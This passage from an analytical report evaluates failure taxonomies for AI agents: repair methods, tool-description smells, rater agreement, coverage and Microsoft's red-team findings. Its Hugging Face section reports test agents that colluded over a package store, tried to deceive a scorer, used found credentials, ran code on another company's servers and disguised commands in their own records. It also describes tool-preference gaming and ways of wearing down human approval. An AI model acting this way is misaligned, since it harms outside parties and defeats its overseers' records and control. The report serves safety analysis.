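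*DAAF* (2026) looks for an editable part of the agent whose replacement would improve the results, then tests the replacement. On telecommunications support tasks that were not used to develop it, it ranked the right target first in 80.72% of cases and recovered 62.65% of failures, but broke 3.23% of the tasks that had worked before. This is more useful to a developer than rescuing a single run, because the changed part stays in the agent and the test counts new failures as well as repaired ones. The result suggests that it helps to know which part to change, which a MAST label does not identify.

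### Smells in tool descriptions

The same question about repair applies to anti-patterns. The largest study for agents, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers the short texts that describe to a model what each tool does and how to call it. The study examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers for "smells", signs of a poor description, by analogy with code smells.

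One of their examples is a tool for fetching share prices. Its description calls for either a period or a start and end, but does not name the date fields or their format. The model therefore tends to enter a long period, and the tool returns years of prices when the user wanted one month. A fork whose description spells out both fields avoids the problem. The email assistant could have a similar fault if its search tool's description mentioned dates without explaining how to enter them.

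Hasan and colleagues compiled six components of a good tool description from published advice and had a language model score each description against them. They found at least one smell in 97.1% of descriptions, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. A warning that applies to nearly every tool gives a developer little idea which tool is causing trouble. It also cannot meet Coplien's standard for anti-patterns, since tools that work well must have smells too.

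They then used language models to fill in all the missing components and ran agents on a benchmark called MCP Universe.

| Measure | Effect of the fuller descriptions |
|---|---|
| Task success | Up by a median of 5.85 percentage points |
| Partial completion of goals | Up by 15.12% |
| Steps per run | Up by a median of 67.46% |
| Cases that got worse | 16.67% |

The gain is real, but each step takes time and another call to the model, and the longer descriptions take up space in its context. Spending the same budget on retries or a better model might have raised success as much, but Hasan and colleagues did not test either.

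The follow-up tests suggest that individual smells are less useful as a guide to repair. Shorter descriptions with only some of the components often did as well as the full versions, but the best combination depended on the model and the type of task. Removing examples never caused a statistically significant loss, so a developer who treated every missing example as a defect would do a lot of writing for no clear benefit. It seems better to start by fixing a vague purpose or an unexplained date field, then test the change on the agent in question.

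*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) instead measured whether a model selects a tool at all. In a controlled experiment that altered tool descriptions, problems with functionality and accuracy had the largest effects on selection. When several servers offered equivalent functions, the one with a description that met the standard had a 72% chance of being selected, against a baseline of 20%. This matters to companies that want agents to use their tools, but a model can prefer a tool without doing its task any better.

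### Task success is not safety

Most of these studies count a repair as a success if the agent completes its task. This partly overlaps with safety. An email assistant that checks its attachments will send the wrong file less often, and sometimes the wrong file is confidential. The studies also show that advice about a particular step can change what an agent does next, which might help prevent harm. But, as with MAST, a run can still count as a success if the agent leaks data along the way.

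In one case from Luan and colleagues, selecting repairs by benchmark score would have favored guessing over declining to answer. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and none of the agents could get the data. With two of the repair methods, the agent reported that it could not determine the answer, and the benchmark marked both responses wrong. After a plain rerun, the agent gave a figure of 30% based on general historical patterns, admitted that it lacked the evidence, and passed.

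The treatment of obstacles is more worrying for safety. Luan and colleagues' third label covers errors and inaccessible information, and its repair instruction is to resolve the condition before going on. That is reasonable if a web page has timed out. But if the email assistant lacks permission to open the payroll folder, the safeguard has worked, and an agent told to resolve the problem might look for another way in. A team trying to reduce its failure count would have to separate the obstacles it wants to remove from those it wants to keep.

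SymTrace can restore what an agent had seen before a given step, but it can't undo what the agent did in the outside world. If the assistant has already sent a contract to a stranger, going back a step and choosing better doesn't retrieve the contract. A label for that kind of failure helps only if it leads to a change before the next run.

Better tool descriptions also carry safety risks. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that some edits to a description could drastically increase how often models used the tool. An attacker can make such edits as easily as an honest developer, and a malicious mail tool could have a clear purpose, well-explained fields and no smells. The additional steps that Hasan and colleagues measured could also expose an agent to more hostile text, although they did not test for that.

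Tool descriptions can help with security if their writers aim for it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies flaws that let untrusted input reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command, without adequate checks. A description written to prevent this would warn the model about unsafe input as well as explain how to use the tool.

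To learn whether a repair makes the email assistant safer, its developer would have to choose a harmful outcome in advance, such as confidential files reaching the wrong people. The developer would then count how often that outcome occurs, and how many tasks the assistant completes, before and after the repair. The tests of CaMeL reported both kinds of result. In a repair study that recorded only completed tasks, the more secure version for teams of agents would have looked worse.

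## Whether different raters give a failure the same label

When the email assistant leaks a contract, one colleague might file the failure under "disobey task specification" and another under "no or incomplete verification". A developer's failure counts can therefore change even when the assistant stays the same. Aviation safety researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents existed, and they have tested it with many more raters.

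### The dispute over HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories on four levels. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann based it on the psychologist James Reason's model of human error in organisations. The lowest level covers unsafe acts, such as a pilot's poor decision. The three levels above it cover the conditions that made the act more likely, failures of supervision, and the influence of the wider organisation.

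Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement between raters. Agreement was higher when raters had more training and when users stayed close to the original framework. Two of the three reviewers were assessing their own system.

In a letter to the journal, Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that the review misrepresented three of the papers. The review listed them as evidence that HFACS is reliable because their overall scores were good, but their authors had found agreement on the actual causes unacceptable. By Burnham's count, only six of the 14 papers specifically examined agreement between raters, and five of those found HFACS unreliable. The Air Force stopped using its version of the system for less serious ground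 accidents in October 2015, which Burnham attributed to this unreliability.

Shappell replied in the same issue that the three disputed papers tested a US military version, which adds 147 finer "nanocodes" such as "checklist error". In Shappell's view, these codes are not part of HFACS, and an organisation whose staff disagree about them should use fewer codes and keep the framework. That is a reasonable defence against those three papers, but Burnham also counted three studies that tested the original HFACS for agreement, and two of them found it unreliable.

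*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study in favour of HFACS. After a two-day course, 125 safety professionals each sorted 95 causes of real accidents into the 19 categories, and did so again two weeks later. Agreement was acceptable overall, both between raters and between each rater's two attempts. The dissertation behind the study (Ergai, 2013) reports that agreement fell below the required minimum for five categories, including two familiar ones, decision errors and inadequate supervision.

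The raters classified short statements extracted from accident reports, five for each category, and did not have to find the causes themselves. Someone had already decided each statement's category, and a statement chosen to represent its category is probably easier to classify than a typical finding from an investigation.

Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, reported much lower agreement among military air traffic staff in Australia. Four controllers and three human factors specialists trained themselves with a workbook, then classified the findings of 14 incident reports. According to Ergai's dissertation, agreement on the category was 36.1% among the controllers and 34.5% among the specialists. Agreement on the four broad levels was 64.8% and 56.4%. In an earlier study by Olsen and Shorrock, which Ergai also describes, four controllers classified the same five reports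 twice, months apart, and chose the same category as before less than half the time.

Olsen's raters also used the original categories and worked from causes the researcher had already identified, so neither nanocodes nor the search for causes can explain their low agreement. Training may partly explain it, since a workbook is a weak substitute for a two-day course. A developer who downloads a failure taxonomy and starts labelling traces is in much the same position as Olsen's controllers.

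### Agreement about what did not happen

The three papers in Burnham's letter are by Paul O'Connor and colleagues, who tested the military version on the kind of people who would use it. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) took 123 naval aviators who had had two hours of hands-on training with the codes and gave each a summary of one of two real accidents. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010) had 22 officers classify an incident from an interview with someone involved in it. Real accident boards work in teams, so in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, O'Connor and Walker (2011) divided 204 students into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from an accident.

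The table shows how many codes passed each study's test of agreement. In the 2008 study, a code needed a score of at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two, at least half the raters or groups had to agree on it.

| Study | Raters | Rejected codes that passed | Chosen codes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor, aeroplane accident | 58 | 72% of 139 | 0 of 7 |
| O'Connor, helicopter accident | 65 | 88% of 137 | 0 of 10 |
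| O'Connor and colleagues | 22 | 84.4% | 22.5% |
| O'Connor and Walker | 30 groups | 91.0% | 14.6% |

In every case, raters agreed far better about what had not caused the accident than about what had. Many of the codes are easy to rule out. If the weather was fine, the equipment worked and the pilot was healthy, a rater can dismiss 35 codes at once.

The zeros in the table slightly understate how much the raters agreed. For a yes-or-no code, the 2008 score is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p is the share of raters who chose it. A code passes only if about 89% of raters choose it or about 89% reject it. "Overconfidence", which 86.2% of the raters chose for the helicopter accident, failed with a score of 0.52. The raters did disagree about the aeroplane accident, for which no code was chosen by more than 77.6% of them. Two experts had listed 21 causes of that accident, and the aviators agreed with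 them significantly more often than chance on only six.

O'Connor blames overlapping codes, noting that the definition of "complacency" mentions an "attitude of overconfidence". This is an odd example, because 80.0% of the raters chose "complacency", so at least two-thirds must have chosen both codes. Another of O'Connor's results supports the explanation better. When most raters had chosen one code in a category, they tended to agree less about rejecting the other codes in it, as would happen if some raters had picked a similar code instead.

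The 22 officers had a mean kappa of 0.75 despite such poor agreement about causes, even though kappa is supposed to correct for easy agreement. Ergai's dissertation describes their statistic as the "free" version of kappa, which assumes that a guessing rater would say yes half the time, even to a code that hardly anyone would choose. In the background's example of 100 email traces, where two raters agreed on 90, the free version gives (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80, while Cohen's kappa gives 0.44. Averaging over codes then raises the result further by including many near-perfect scores for causes that nobody considered.

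Positive agreement avoids this problem by ignoring the cases in which both raters say no:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of cases that both raters marked yes, and b and c are the numbers that each rater alone marked yes. In the email example, both raters saw a planted instruction take effect in 5 traces, and each rater saw it in 5 more that the other did not. Positive agreement is 10/20 = 0.50, so when one rater reports the failure, the other confirms it half the time. The same calculation for the no labels gives 170/180, or about 0.94. Someone investigating leaks needs the positive agreement, because the traces marked yes are the ones that lead to repairs.

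### What MAST's scores show

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST. That figure comes from three rounds in which their annotators refined the definitions, using five traces per round and spending about ten hours in total resolving disagreements. This process is a sensible way to write definitions, but the kappa mostly shows that three people can agree on the categories after discussing them at length. It does not show that someone who had only the written definitions would label the same traces the same way.

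The early history of HFACS suggests that agreement might fall when a taxonomy is applied to a new kind of accident or failure. Ergai recounts that kappa rose from 0.65–0.70 to 0.93–0.95 as the developers refined the categories on military accidents. When they moved on to two sets of commercial aviation accidents, kappa was 0.65 for one set and 0.75 for the other.

MAST also scored lower on new material, though the drop was smaller. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 on two systems they had not used to develop the taxonomy. Their introduction presents this as a result for their AI annotator, but they later describe it as an extra round of human labelling. If the later description is right, this is the best evidence for MAST, because the definitions were fixed by then. However, the sample was tiny. They released 21 traces that three experts had each labelled, and the first three rounds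 account for 15, which leaves six for the extra round.

The AI annotator matters more for the published counts because it labelled almost all of the 1,642 traces. Cemri and colleagues compared its labels with those of the human experts, first without giving it example labels and then with some.

| AI annotator | Accuracy | Kappa | Failures it found | Its labels that were right | Positive agreement |
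|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 89% | 0.58 | 62% | 68% | 0.64 |
| With examples | 94% | 0.77 | 77% | 83% | 0.80 |

The last column, F1, is a common score for classifiers and has the same formula as positive agreement. A few examples made a large difference, which suggests that the definitions alone do not settle how to apply the labels. Even with the examples, the annotator missed almost a quarter of the failures the experts marked.

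The accuracy figures look better than they are, because an annotator that found no failures would have been right in about 85% of its decisions. This estimate follows from the accuracy of 94% and the kappa of 0.77, which together imply chance agreement of about 0.74. Two raters would agree that often by chance if each said yes about 15% of the time.

If yes labels were equally common in the human rounds, a kappa of 0.88 means a positive agreement of about 0.90, and 0.79 means about 0.82. MAST's good average therefore does not depend on both raters answering no in the way the military codes' average did. But five traces with 14 possible labels give each rater only 70 decisions, about 11 of them yes. At a kappa of 0.88, two raters would have disagreed on about two of the 70, and each further disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.05.

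Average agreement over 14 modes is also a poor guide to agreement on the rare ones. "Information withholding" made up less than 1% of the labels in the full set of traces, so it may hardly have come up in the 21 that the experts labelled. If it never came up, the experts could have agreed perfectly on it just by never using the label.

### How instructions change the labels

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) began as an attempt to measure one kind of reasoning error and became a study of the measurement itself. It used mathematical word problems in 11 languages rather than agent traces, but its method was similar to that of many agent studies. Twelve models attempted the problems, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, also served as the inspector, which read all the models' work and classified the mistakes.

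The main error under study, which Beesetty named Compositional Collapse, occurs when a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. For example, its solution might state that a rate changes partway through and then apply the old rate throughout. A related category, Reasoning Drift, covers solutions that start correctly but later introduce an error that spreads. The rate example fits both definitions. The other two categories were for broken formatting and for everything else.

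The inspector looked for evidence of each category separately. A program then gave every wrong answer one label by testing for the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse came first and was the most common failure in all 12 models. When Beesetty tested for Drift first, Drift became the most common failure in 11 of them.

Half of the 1,546 wrong answers had evidence for more than one category, almost always Collapse and Drift together. The share of failures labelled Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order of the categories. The higher figure includes every failure with any evidence of Collapse, and the lower one includes only those with no evidence of anything else. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who sees only one could easily miss that it depends on the order as well as on the models.

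MAST avoids this problem by allowing several labels per trace. AgentRx avoids it by basing its single label on which unrecovered failure came first, not on the order of tests. A developer's quick script that assigns one label per failed email could easily have the same problem.

Beesetty then asked native speakers of each of the 11 languages to review 179 of the solutions. The speakers and the inspector almost always agreed on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.93. For the 142 answers that the speakers judged wrong, kappa on whether the mistake was a Collapse was only 0.09. Both saw a Collapse in 38 of these cases and neither did in 34. The inspector alone saw one in 56, and the speaker alone in 14.

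Positive agreement here is 76/146, or 0.52, slightly higher than in the email example, where kappa was 0.44. But Collapse was a common label, so raters who assigned it at random, at the rates these raters used, would have had a positive agreement of 0.47, compared with just 0.10 in the email example. Positive agreement does not correct for chance, so it needs to be reported with kappa or the underlying counts.

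A kappa of 0.09 could mean that the category is too vague to apply consistently or that the rater applied it oddly. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker for each language review the same 142 answers. These reviewers marked 21 answers as unclear, which left 121. Beesetty also reran the same AI model with the human reviewers' instructions, and it gave a definite verdict on 106 of the 121.

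| Raters compared | Answers | Kappa for Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First and second human reviewer | 121 | 0.659 |
| First human reviewer and original inspector | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second human reviewer and original inspector | 121 | 0.094 |
| First human reviewer and same model with human instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second human reviewer and same model with human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| Original inspector and same model with human instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

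When given the human reviewers' instructions, the model agreed with the second reviewer almost as well as the two reviewers agreed with each other, but it agreed much less with its own earlier labels. Its original instructions differed in four ways. They counted details that a model had invented as well as those it had noticed, told the inspector to search every solution for each kind of failure and to judge against the reference answer, and gave no example. The human reviewers had an example and answered one yes-or-no question about each wrong answer.

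Beesetty cannot tell which of these differences mattered most. The two reviewers also saw the same example, so they may have agreed partly because it led them both to read the category narrowly. The study covers only one category and eight types of school-level problem, and Beesetty was the first reviewer for one of the languages. But the rerun kept the model and the solutions the same, so it is still strong evidence that the wording of the instructions can determine whether an AI rater agrees with people.

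The inspector labelled 1.81 times as many answers Collapse as the first reviewers did, and much of the excess came from two faulty translations. In one set of problems, a man's dogs each have 13 puppies "with spots", and the solver must find what share of all the animals is spotted. The Bengali and Chinese versions didn't mention the puppies' spots. The reference answer was still 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, which models working in Bengali typically answered. The inspector marked 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers as Collapse, while the two rounds of human reviewers marked 4 and 8. Without that set of problems, the inspector used the label only 1.17 times as often as the first reviewers.

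From these results, Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates between models:

1. If a program tests for categories in order, change the order. If the most common category changes, report a figure that does not depend on the order, such as the share of failures with any evidence of each category.
2. Report how many failures have evidence for more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample independently, and include the hard cases. An early sample from six languages had shown almost no difference in how often the inspector and the reviewers used the label, because the first languages to come back were the ones in which the models did best.
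4. If the AI rater uses a label more or less often than people do, look at the individual cases responsible before reporting the difference as a bias.

The first two take almost no work because they reuse existing labels. The third takes more work, but only the second round of human reviewers showed that the inspector, rather than the category, was at fault.

Two raters can give similar overall rates for a failure while labeling different runs. Outside the set with the faulty translations, the inspector saw Collapse in 56.5% of the wrong answers and the first reviewers saw it in 48.2%, although kappa was just 0.18. Similar rates may be enough to track a trend, but a developer who wants to find and fix a problem in the affected traces needs raters who pick the same traces.

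### Broad and fine labels

Raters generally agree more easily on broad categories than on finer ones, as Olsen's air traffic staff did. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for debates between AI agents. Its taxonomy divides six broad categories, such as failures of consensus, into finer labels such as "premature consensus" and "answer drift". Three annotators labelled each of 200 failed debates and could assign several labels to one debate.

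Pitre and colleagues measured agreement as the number of labels that raters shared, divided by the number that any of them used. Agreement was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the finer labels. Those figures correspond roughly to a positive agreement of 0.90 and 0.84, so the extra detail reduced agreement only modestly.

AI models that read a whole debate and assigned the labels directly did much worse. Pitre and colleagues judged them too unreliable because the results varied widely across models and labels and were especially weak for the finer labels. The models could sometimes recognise a broad failure of consensus or recovery, but they did poorly when a label required them to follow a piece of evidence through the discussion, tie a failure to a particular turn, or decide whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

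The researchers got better results when they split the task into steps. A model first summarised what had gone wrong in a debate and suggested short tags, each with evidence and a justification. Later steps assigned the tags to a broad category and then to a finer label. Compared with the final human labels, this procedure had an F1 score of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the finer ones, which is about as well as the annotators matched one another.

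A single good score does not guarantee stable labels, though. In a related experiment, a model checked 304 debates for premature consensus twice, using nearly identical definitions. The two runs agreed on 81.2% of the debates, with a kappa of 0.62. The small changes in wording and the model's randomness may each explain some of the disagreement. A developer who relabels traces after each update to an email assistant could mistake this variation for progress.

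The instructions also affected a comparison between successful and failed debates. Communication failures appeared in 34.6% of the successful debates but only 18.4% of the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues attribute this mostly to their prompts. The prompt for successful debates asked for any error and did not reveal the outcome, which led to labels for minor lapses that went unlabeled in the failed debates. The researchers therefore interpret only the large differences between the two groups. Testing whether an anti-pattern is more common in failures, as Coplien's standard requires, means labeling both groups with the same instructions.

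### One label, several causes

Even perfect agreement between raters does not show that failures with the same label have the same cause. Suppose two raters read 100 traces from the email assistant and mark the same 20 as "sent a confidential file to someone with no right to see it". Their kappa and positive agreement are both 1, even if planted instructions caused some of the leaks and faulty searches caused the others.

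*Repair or Resample?* reduces MAST to four labels to choose repairs. Merging categories this way would probably raise agreement between raters, but each label would cover more causes. The military nanocodes added detail to HFACS because critics had called it too coarse to suggest remedies, but raters could not apply the codes consistently.

The dog problems show that a confident label can be wrong about the cause of a failure. The inspector recorded a failure of reasoning because the models ignored the dogs' spots, but the translated questions they were given never mentioned spots. A second rater with the same instructions might well have agreed with the inspector. Beesetty discovered the omission only by reading the translations.

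## Whether the lists contain the failures that later occur

Raters can only choose from the entries in their catalogue. If the email assistant fails in a way no entry describes, two raters may both choose the nearest one, and their agreement will hide the missing entry. Coverage is the share of real failures for which a catalogue has an entry. Measuring it requires a catalogue, a separate record of failures, and a rule for deciding when a failure matches an entry. One of the few direct tests of coverage comes from medicine.

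### Two hospital teams and 22 incidents

Shebl and colleagues tested FMEA on two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. In 2009, teams at two teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust separately analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the drugs. Of the 70 people invited, 14 took part. The researchers then searched the trust's incident database for the three years to January 2009 and found 22 reports within the scope of the analysis.

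Thirteen of the 22 incidents (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

The incidents happened before the teams met, so the teams had missed a problem that their colleagues had already reported several times. Most of the shortfall came from one missing entry, "dose omitted". Adding it would have raised coverage from 13 incidents to 20, so a list's length is a poor guide to its coverage.

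The teams did understand the process. A researcher who spent two weeks shadowing pharmacists on the wards drew a flowchart with the same main steps as theirs. Perhaps someone going through a flowchart pictures each step going wrong, such as a nurse giving too much of the drug, and forgets that the step may not happen at all. STPA prompts analysts to consider omissions, because its first type of unsafe control action is a needed command that nobody gives. For the email assistant, the equivalent is never replying to a supplier.

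With only 22 incidents, the true coverage could plausibly be from about 39% to 77%. The database also contains only what staff noticed and chose to report. Shebl and colleagues asked the 56 people who had not joined the teams to review the lists, but only three replied. One pointed out further omissions, including checks for allergies. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources of information besides their own experience, and the trust's incident database would have been an obvious one.

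### Why the risk scores mislead

The teams' scores also matched the incident reports poorly. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams usually scored severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, but the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams tended to imagine the worst, whereas the staff knew how each incident had turned out.

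The risk priority number would be unsound even if the scores were accurate. In the earlier example, the email assistant's curt replies and its leak of a confidential file tied at 192. Because the scales are ordinal, squaring each severity score would lose no information, but the leak would then get 64 × 3 × 8 = 1,536 and the curt replies 9 × 8 × 8 = 576. Taking the square root of each original severity score would instead put the curt replies first, at about 111 against 68. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, even though the assistant and the team's judgements stay the same.

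The possible results are also unevenly spaced. Shebl and colleagues note that no combination of scores produces 88% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The highest result is 1,000 and the next is 900, so a one-point difference on one scale can change the result by 100. Yet 24 different combinations produce 120. A team that wants a ranking could sort failures by severity and use probability to break ties, which uses only the order of the scores.

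### Microsoft's list after a year of attacks

In June 2026, after its red team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents, Microsoft added seven failure modes to its April 2025 taxonomy. The table lists each one with the closest entries in the original taxonomy and in OWASP's December 2025 list.

| Added in June 2026 | What happens | Closest entry, Microsoft 2025 | Closest entry, OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
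| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin or other outside component carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Compromised tools | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | Takeover of an existing agent | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent does not check | Impersonation of a trusted agent | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
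| Computer-use visual attack | An agent that works through a screen obeys instructions hidden in what it sees | None | Agent Goal Hijack, in part |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps | Cross-domain prompt injection, in part | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A tool server exploits the trust that the Model Context Protocol gives it | Compromised tools | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
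| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, prompt structure or approval rules | None | None |

Some of these matches are debatable. Microsoft says the 2025 taxonomy had no meaningful precedent for the visual attacks and covered goal hijacking and plugin abuse only in more general terms. The other matches follow from the definitions. On this reading, five of the seven additions are narrower versions of existing entries, so the 2025 taxonomy missed either two failure modes or seven, depending on how closely an entry has to fit. Broad entries are very hard to prove wrong because almost any incident will fit one of them.

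The red team confirmed several of the 2025 entries. It got past human approval more consistently than it exploited any other weakness, either by wearing people down with repeated requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Prompt injection through outside content was the most reliable way into a system, and the team often combined it with memory poisoning. The 2025 taxonomy had classed all three as existing failures. None of the main findings Microsoft describes concerns an entry classed as novel, such as the insertion of malicious agents.

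Microsoft also says that the year's findings "falsified" some predictions, but its announcement does not identify them. A developer would need that information to decide which entries to stop testing for. The announcement also omits the number of engagements and describes frequencies only as "high" or "very high".

The Microsoft team that wrote the taxonomy also carried out the attacks and judged which predictions had held up, and a team that plans its tests from a list will tend to find what is on it. Red teaming also reveals little about failures with no attacker, such as the loss of organisational knowledge, which is also in the 2025 taxonomy. All seven additions describe either an attack or something an attacker can exploit. A stronger test would use an incident that the team had no part in choosing, and one happened the following month.

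### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

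OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had these impossible tasks. They found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments.

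The agents worked out the benchmark's answers within hours. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer. OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet, but the agents still could not reach much of what they wanted. The next day, the same agent found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated files, including credentials for its live systems. Another agent then ran code on the company's servers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also disguised tool calls so that the record showed one command while a different one ran.

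According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models were running with reduced safeguards. The incident therefore does not show how often ordinary deployed agents would behave this way, but the lists published by then can still be checked against it.

Several entries in OWASP's list could apply. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises Identity and Privilege Abuse as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials or access, and Cascading Failures as errors that spread from one agent to others. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate Rogue Agents with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's guide to that entry, includes reward hacking (gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task) and collusion between agents.

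| What happened | Microsoft, 2025 and 2026 | OWASP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supposedly separate agents exchanged messages through a package store | Insufficient isolation | No close match |
| Agents gave one another work outside their tasks | No close match | Rogue Agents |
| They tried to deceive the scorer | No close match | Rogue Agents |
| They used login credentials they had found | Excessive agency, loosely | Identity and Privilege Abuse, in part |
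| They ran code on another company's servers | Excessive agency, loosely | Unexpected Code Execution |
| One agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others | No close match | Cascading Failures, in part |
| They disguised commands in their own records | Decisions nobody can trace, which is only the effect | Rogue Agents |

The entries that partly match these failures were written with inherited credentials and spreading errors in mind. Here, the agents had found the credentials, and a working attack spread from agent to agent. OWASP's entry on inter-agent communication is mainly about forged or tampered messages, whereas the problem here was that most of the messages were genuine.

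OWASP's list therefore covers agents that coordinate unprompted, but no entry in Microsoft's fits them well. The closest, inter-agent trust escalation, starts with a compromised agent. Goal hijacking fits only loosely, because it assumes that an adversary plants the instructions, and here they came from other agents in the same tests. Agents that reached the message board did act on other agents' requests, much as the email assistant obeys a line in a stranger's message.

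The message board was "unprompted" only in the sense that nobody told the agents to set one up. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had involved collaboration in certain cases, which could explain why they joined in so readily. METR did not investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope.

An entry can cover an incident without helping anyone prevent it. The Rogue Agents entry covers three of the seven rows, but a team could test its model for deceptive answers, consider the entry addressed, and never examine the package store. As METR understands it, nobody had designed the store to keep its users' activity separate. The store worked as intended, like the mailing list in the STPA example, and the danger came from connecting it to agents that OpenAI wanted to isolate.

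Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* has a category called Agentic Autonomy Failures, whose controls are closer to what OpenAI needed. They include limits on network access, independent checks of results, and complete audit trails of messages and tool calls. The disguised commands show that an audit trail is reliable only if agents cannot alter it.

The incident also shows that one of Microsoft's defences helps a company only as long as the agents are doing what the company wants. In June, Microsoft had advised companies to give agents cryptographic identities, so that one agent can't pose as another. During the incident, the agents set up such a scheme themselves after one had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 of them posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages.

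Before July, the better evidence for a new entry was inside OpenAI. METR says the company's agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Public lists cannot include failures that companies have not disclosed or have not yet recognised as failures.

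METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in their work and could not rule out deliberate deception. The account of the main events does not depend on the details most likely to be wrong, but figures such as the number of disguised commands are less certain. One notorious incident cannot show what share of later failures the lists contain, although METR notes that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards too.

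### What agent safety tests leave out

Researchers can generate new failures and check whether existing safety tests would have prepared an agent for them, instead of waiting for incidents. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, a tool built to do this. The researchers applied it to three sets of safety tests, each covering four settings, such as email or travel booking.

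SafeAudit first uses a language model to turn each existing test into a short rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour in that test, and reduces these rules to a compact set. It then generates new cases from plausible sequences of tool calls and varied user requests, mostly without a malicious user. It adds the rules to the agent's instructions one by one, and counts any case that still leads to unsafe behaviour after the last rule as "uncovered".

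In one case, a user asks an agent to handle an invoice using the payment link in the same email. The agent replies to the correct email but takes the link from a different, forwarded message that may be malicious. The existing tests included no similar case, and the office's email assistant could easily make the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues generated 500 cases for each setting. The table gives the average uncovered share across each test set's four settings, for the three models in the main experiment.

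| Existing tests | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing tests leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. This fairly summarizes the overall average, but none of the 12 results for AgentHarm reached 20%. The percentages are shares of all the cases SafeAudit generated, including those in which the agent behaved safely, and they don't measure how often such cases arise in real use.

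The measure depends on the agent as well as the tests. On the email tests from Agent-SafetyBench, the uncovered share was 56.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% for GPT-5. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its better ability to apply the rules to new situations. An "uncovered" case may therefore be one where a suitable rule exists but the agent fails to follow it. The measure also depends on the judge. When GPT-4.1 replaced the usual AI judge, the email figure for GPT-4o-mini fell to 45.8%.

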